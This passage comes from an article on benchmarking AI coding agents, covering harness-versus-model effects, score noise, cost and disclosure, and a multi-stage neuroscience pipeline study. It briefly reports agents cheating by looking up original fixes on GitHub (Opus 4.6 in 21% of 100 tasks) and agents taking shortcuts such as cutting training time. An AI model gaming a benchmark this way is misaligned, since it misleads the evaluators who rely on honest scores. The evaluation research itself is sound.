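| The vendors' own reports | 53.4% | 57.7% |

Each independent tester ran both models in one simple harness, yet the two testers found different winners, by 6 and 7 points. Their test conditions differed as well as their harnesses. CAIS removed each project's version history and blocked access to GitHub, because agents with a command line had been looking up the original fix. Morph relays a report that Opus 4.6 did this in 21% of 100 tasks with mini-swe-agent, whose developers have since closed the loophole. It is unknown whether such lookups affected Scale's results, but they would not explain the reversal, because cheating by Opus would have raised its score on Scale's leaderboard, where it lost.

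A vendor's own harness is not always the best one for its model. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code came last with 58.0%, and ForgeCode, from another company, came first with 79.8%. Some of this lead may not carry over to other work. Nadgir and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a harness to a fixed benchmark can fit it to that benchmark's peculiarities.

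The best way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to test every model in every harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale, with three models, three harnesses and 100 programming tasks, each run twice. The minimal harness had no retries and did not check results. The improved harness shortened the record and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

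| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio mostly reflects which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models because a leaderboard had placed them close together, and three harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Adding a weak model or removing the minimal harness would have made the ratio much smaller.

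They also count six reversals of order in nine comparisons between harnesses. Most of the leads involved are 2.5 points or less, too small to distinguish from chance with only 100 tasks. The steady improvement from the minimal to the full harness in all three models is much more convincing than the reversals.

A grid costs more because the number of combinations is the number of models times the number of harnesses. Starace's study had 6,255 planned runs. Testers can save money by running fewer tasks in each combination. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of runs on their nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, and that running about 14 tasks per benchmark, for $8,144, would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. For the same number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the expected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

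### Noise, versions and budgets

Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if the score is noisy. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, this margin is 3.6 points for 731 tasks, 10 for 100 tasks and 16 for 39 tasks. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as large, or about 5 points for 731 tasks. Model K's 4-point win in the example would fall within that margin. When both agents attempt the same tasks, testers can compare them task by task, which usually narrows the margin.

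Agents' results also vary between runs of the same task, and the average can hide this. In the corrected ComtradeBench, GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average of eight models but scored 0 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the mean. A company that has to repair each failure by hand may prefer the model with the better worst case.

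A model's name does not fully identify it. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so Starace used dated versions where possible, but could not do so for the preview version of Gemini. Settings also matter, and Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as different models.

Limits on steps, time and money also affect scores. In some rows of Scale's leaderboard, agents could take 250 steps, while in others they could take only 50 and had a limited budget. The top five rows also use a different harness from the rest, so even this standard leaderboard is not a strictly controlled comparison. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task on machines with eight processors, so an agent that needs more time would score lower there than under a longer limit.

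A model can solve about as many tasks in one harness as in another at a very different cost. In September 2026 the research institute imec compared Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, Pi, using two open models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In the results Morph reproduces, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 tasks in Codex for $22.80 of computing time, and 32 in Claude Code for $45.00. On GAIA's harder questions, the cost per correct answer in Starace's study ranged from $0.23 to $1.20, and the cheapest combination, Gemini with a plan written in advance, was also the most accurate.

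Readers can interpret a score only if the tester discloses whatever could have changed it. Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to identify the model, harness version, computing environment and test version. They also want at least one extra run in which something other than the model changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that covers tools, the handling of long records, retry rules, checks on results, limits, logs and permissions. Testers should also report the number of repeat runs, the cost and the reasoning effort.

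Some leaderboards already disclose some of their test conditions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* keeps a dated log of changes to its harness and explains how it prevents agents from finding the answers. Vals AI gives the harness, cost and time for each result on a coding leaderboard. There, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 both score 82.0% in the same harness, at costs of $2.42 and $0.35. Disclosure lets readers see which comparisons are valid, even when conditions differ.

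### Passing the stages and failing the pipeline

Agents increasingly take on long jobs with many stages, and testers can score each stage separately or only the final result. If one mistake spoils the result and failures are independent, an agent that gets each of ten stages right 95% of the time completes only about 60% of jobs (0.95¹⁰).

To finish 90% of ten-stage jobs, an agent would need to complete each stage about 99% of the time, assuming that failures at different stages are independent. Without that assumption, an agent that completes each stage 95% of the time could finish up to 95% of jobs if the same difficult jobs cause all the failures, but only 50% if no job has more than one failure. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do better than multiplying the stage success rates would predict.

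The formula also assumes that an agent handles each stage as well within the whole job as it does alone. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) shows that this can be wrong. In the study, agents had to write software that analyses videos of fruit flies to find out whether activating particular neurons with light changes how the flies walk. The analysis has seven stages, including tracking each fly's body, locating 21 points on it, recognising when it walks, and finally comparing ten fly strains statistically with a control group.

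The researchers gave agents each stage separately, then the whole pipeline, with three runs each. They judged the results against human labels or the scientists' own software. On separate stages, agents nearly always passed those that computed features of behaviour and recognised walking, but none of the 12 attempts at body tracking succeeded. The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.4 failed every attempt at locating the 21 points in Terminus-2 but mostly passed in Codex, while Opus 4.6 passed one of the harder stages in Terminus-2 but never in Claude Code.

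No run of the whole pipeline passed the final comparison, whether the agents received detailed instructions for every stage or only the overall goal. Multiplying the stages' pass rates would have predicted this, since body tracking failed every time when tested alone. The researchers therefore ran two oracle tests on the software the agents had written from the detailed instructions. The first replaced the body tracking with the correct tracks, and the second gave the final stage correct data from every earlier stage. The table shows the average score for the final comparison, where 1 is a pass, and the number of runs that passed.

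| Input to the final stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage tested alone | 1.00 (3 of 3) | 0.73 (1 of 3) |
| Agent's own pipeline | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.30 (0 of 3) |
| Pipeline with correct body tracking | 0.53 (0 of 3) | 0.33 (0 of 3) |
| Correct data from all earlier stages | 0.93 (2 of 3) | 0.83 (1 of 3) |

Correct body tracking hardly helped, so this stage, which the agents could never do, was not the only thing stopping them. Correct data from all the earlier stages recovered most of the lost score, but only three of the six runs passed. With this data, Codex did as well as it had on the final stage alone, which suggests that the earlier stages caused its failure. One Claude Code run still failed the final stage, which Claude Code had always passed alone, so its final stage may also have been worse when written as part of the whole pipeline. Three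 runs per agent are too few to be sure.

Other stages clearly got worse. The researchers tested the software for locating the 21 points on separate data that errors in earlier stages could not affect. Claude Code's average score still fell from 1.38 alone to 0.70 within the pipeline, and Codex's fell from 1.36 to 0.25. Nearly half of the trained models that the agents submitted for this stage and for recognising walking broke the required format and could not run in the test, although the instructions were the same. The agents also took shortcuts, such as training for less time. Stage scores therefore overestimated what the agents would do in a long job, for reasons other than errors passing from one stage to the next.

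These results come from one pipeline and early-2026 models. Later models score much higher on long programming tasks and might manage the whole pipeline better. The method would still be useful, because a final score of 0.47 doesn't show which of the seven stages to repair.

Gorinova and colleagues add that finding the fault in a programming agent is slow. A single task can take hours and yields little more than a pass or a fail, so developers have to rerun the whole agent with one part changed at a time. Gorinova and colleagues want benchmarks to score components separately, just as programmers test individual functions before testing a whole program.

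In the fly study, agents passed some stages when tested on them alone but failed the same stages in sequence, which shows the limits of separate tests. The study also suggests that testers can evaluate both the whole job and its stages by running the whole job and scoring the intermediate results. Horstmann and colleagues could do this for only some stages, because they could not compare the later measurements with the reference unless the agent's tracks matched the right flies. Inserting the correct tracks let them score two more stages, and the results for both were worse than when the stages were tested alone. Supplying correct data after each stage in turn would narrow down the source of the failure further. Testers would have to rerun only the agent's finished software, not the agent itself, but they would need a trusted reference result for every stage.
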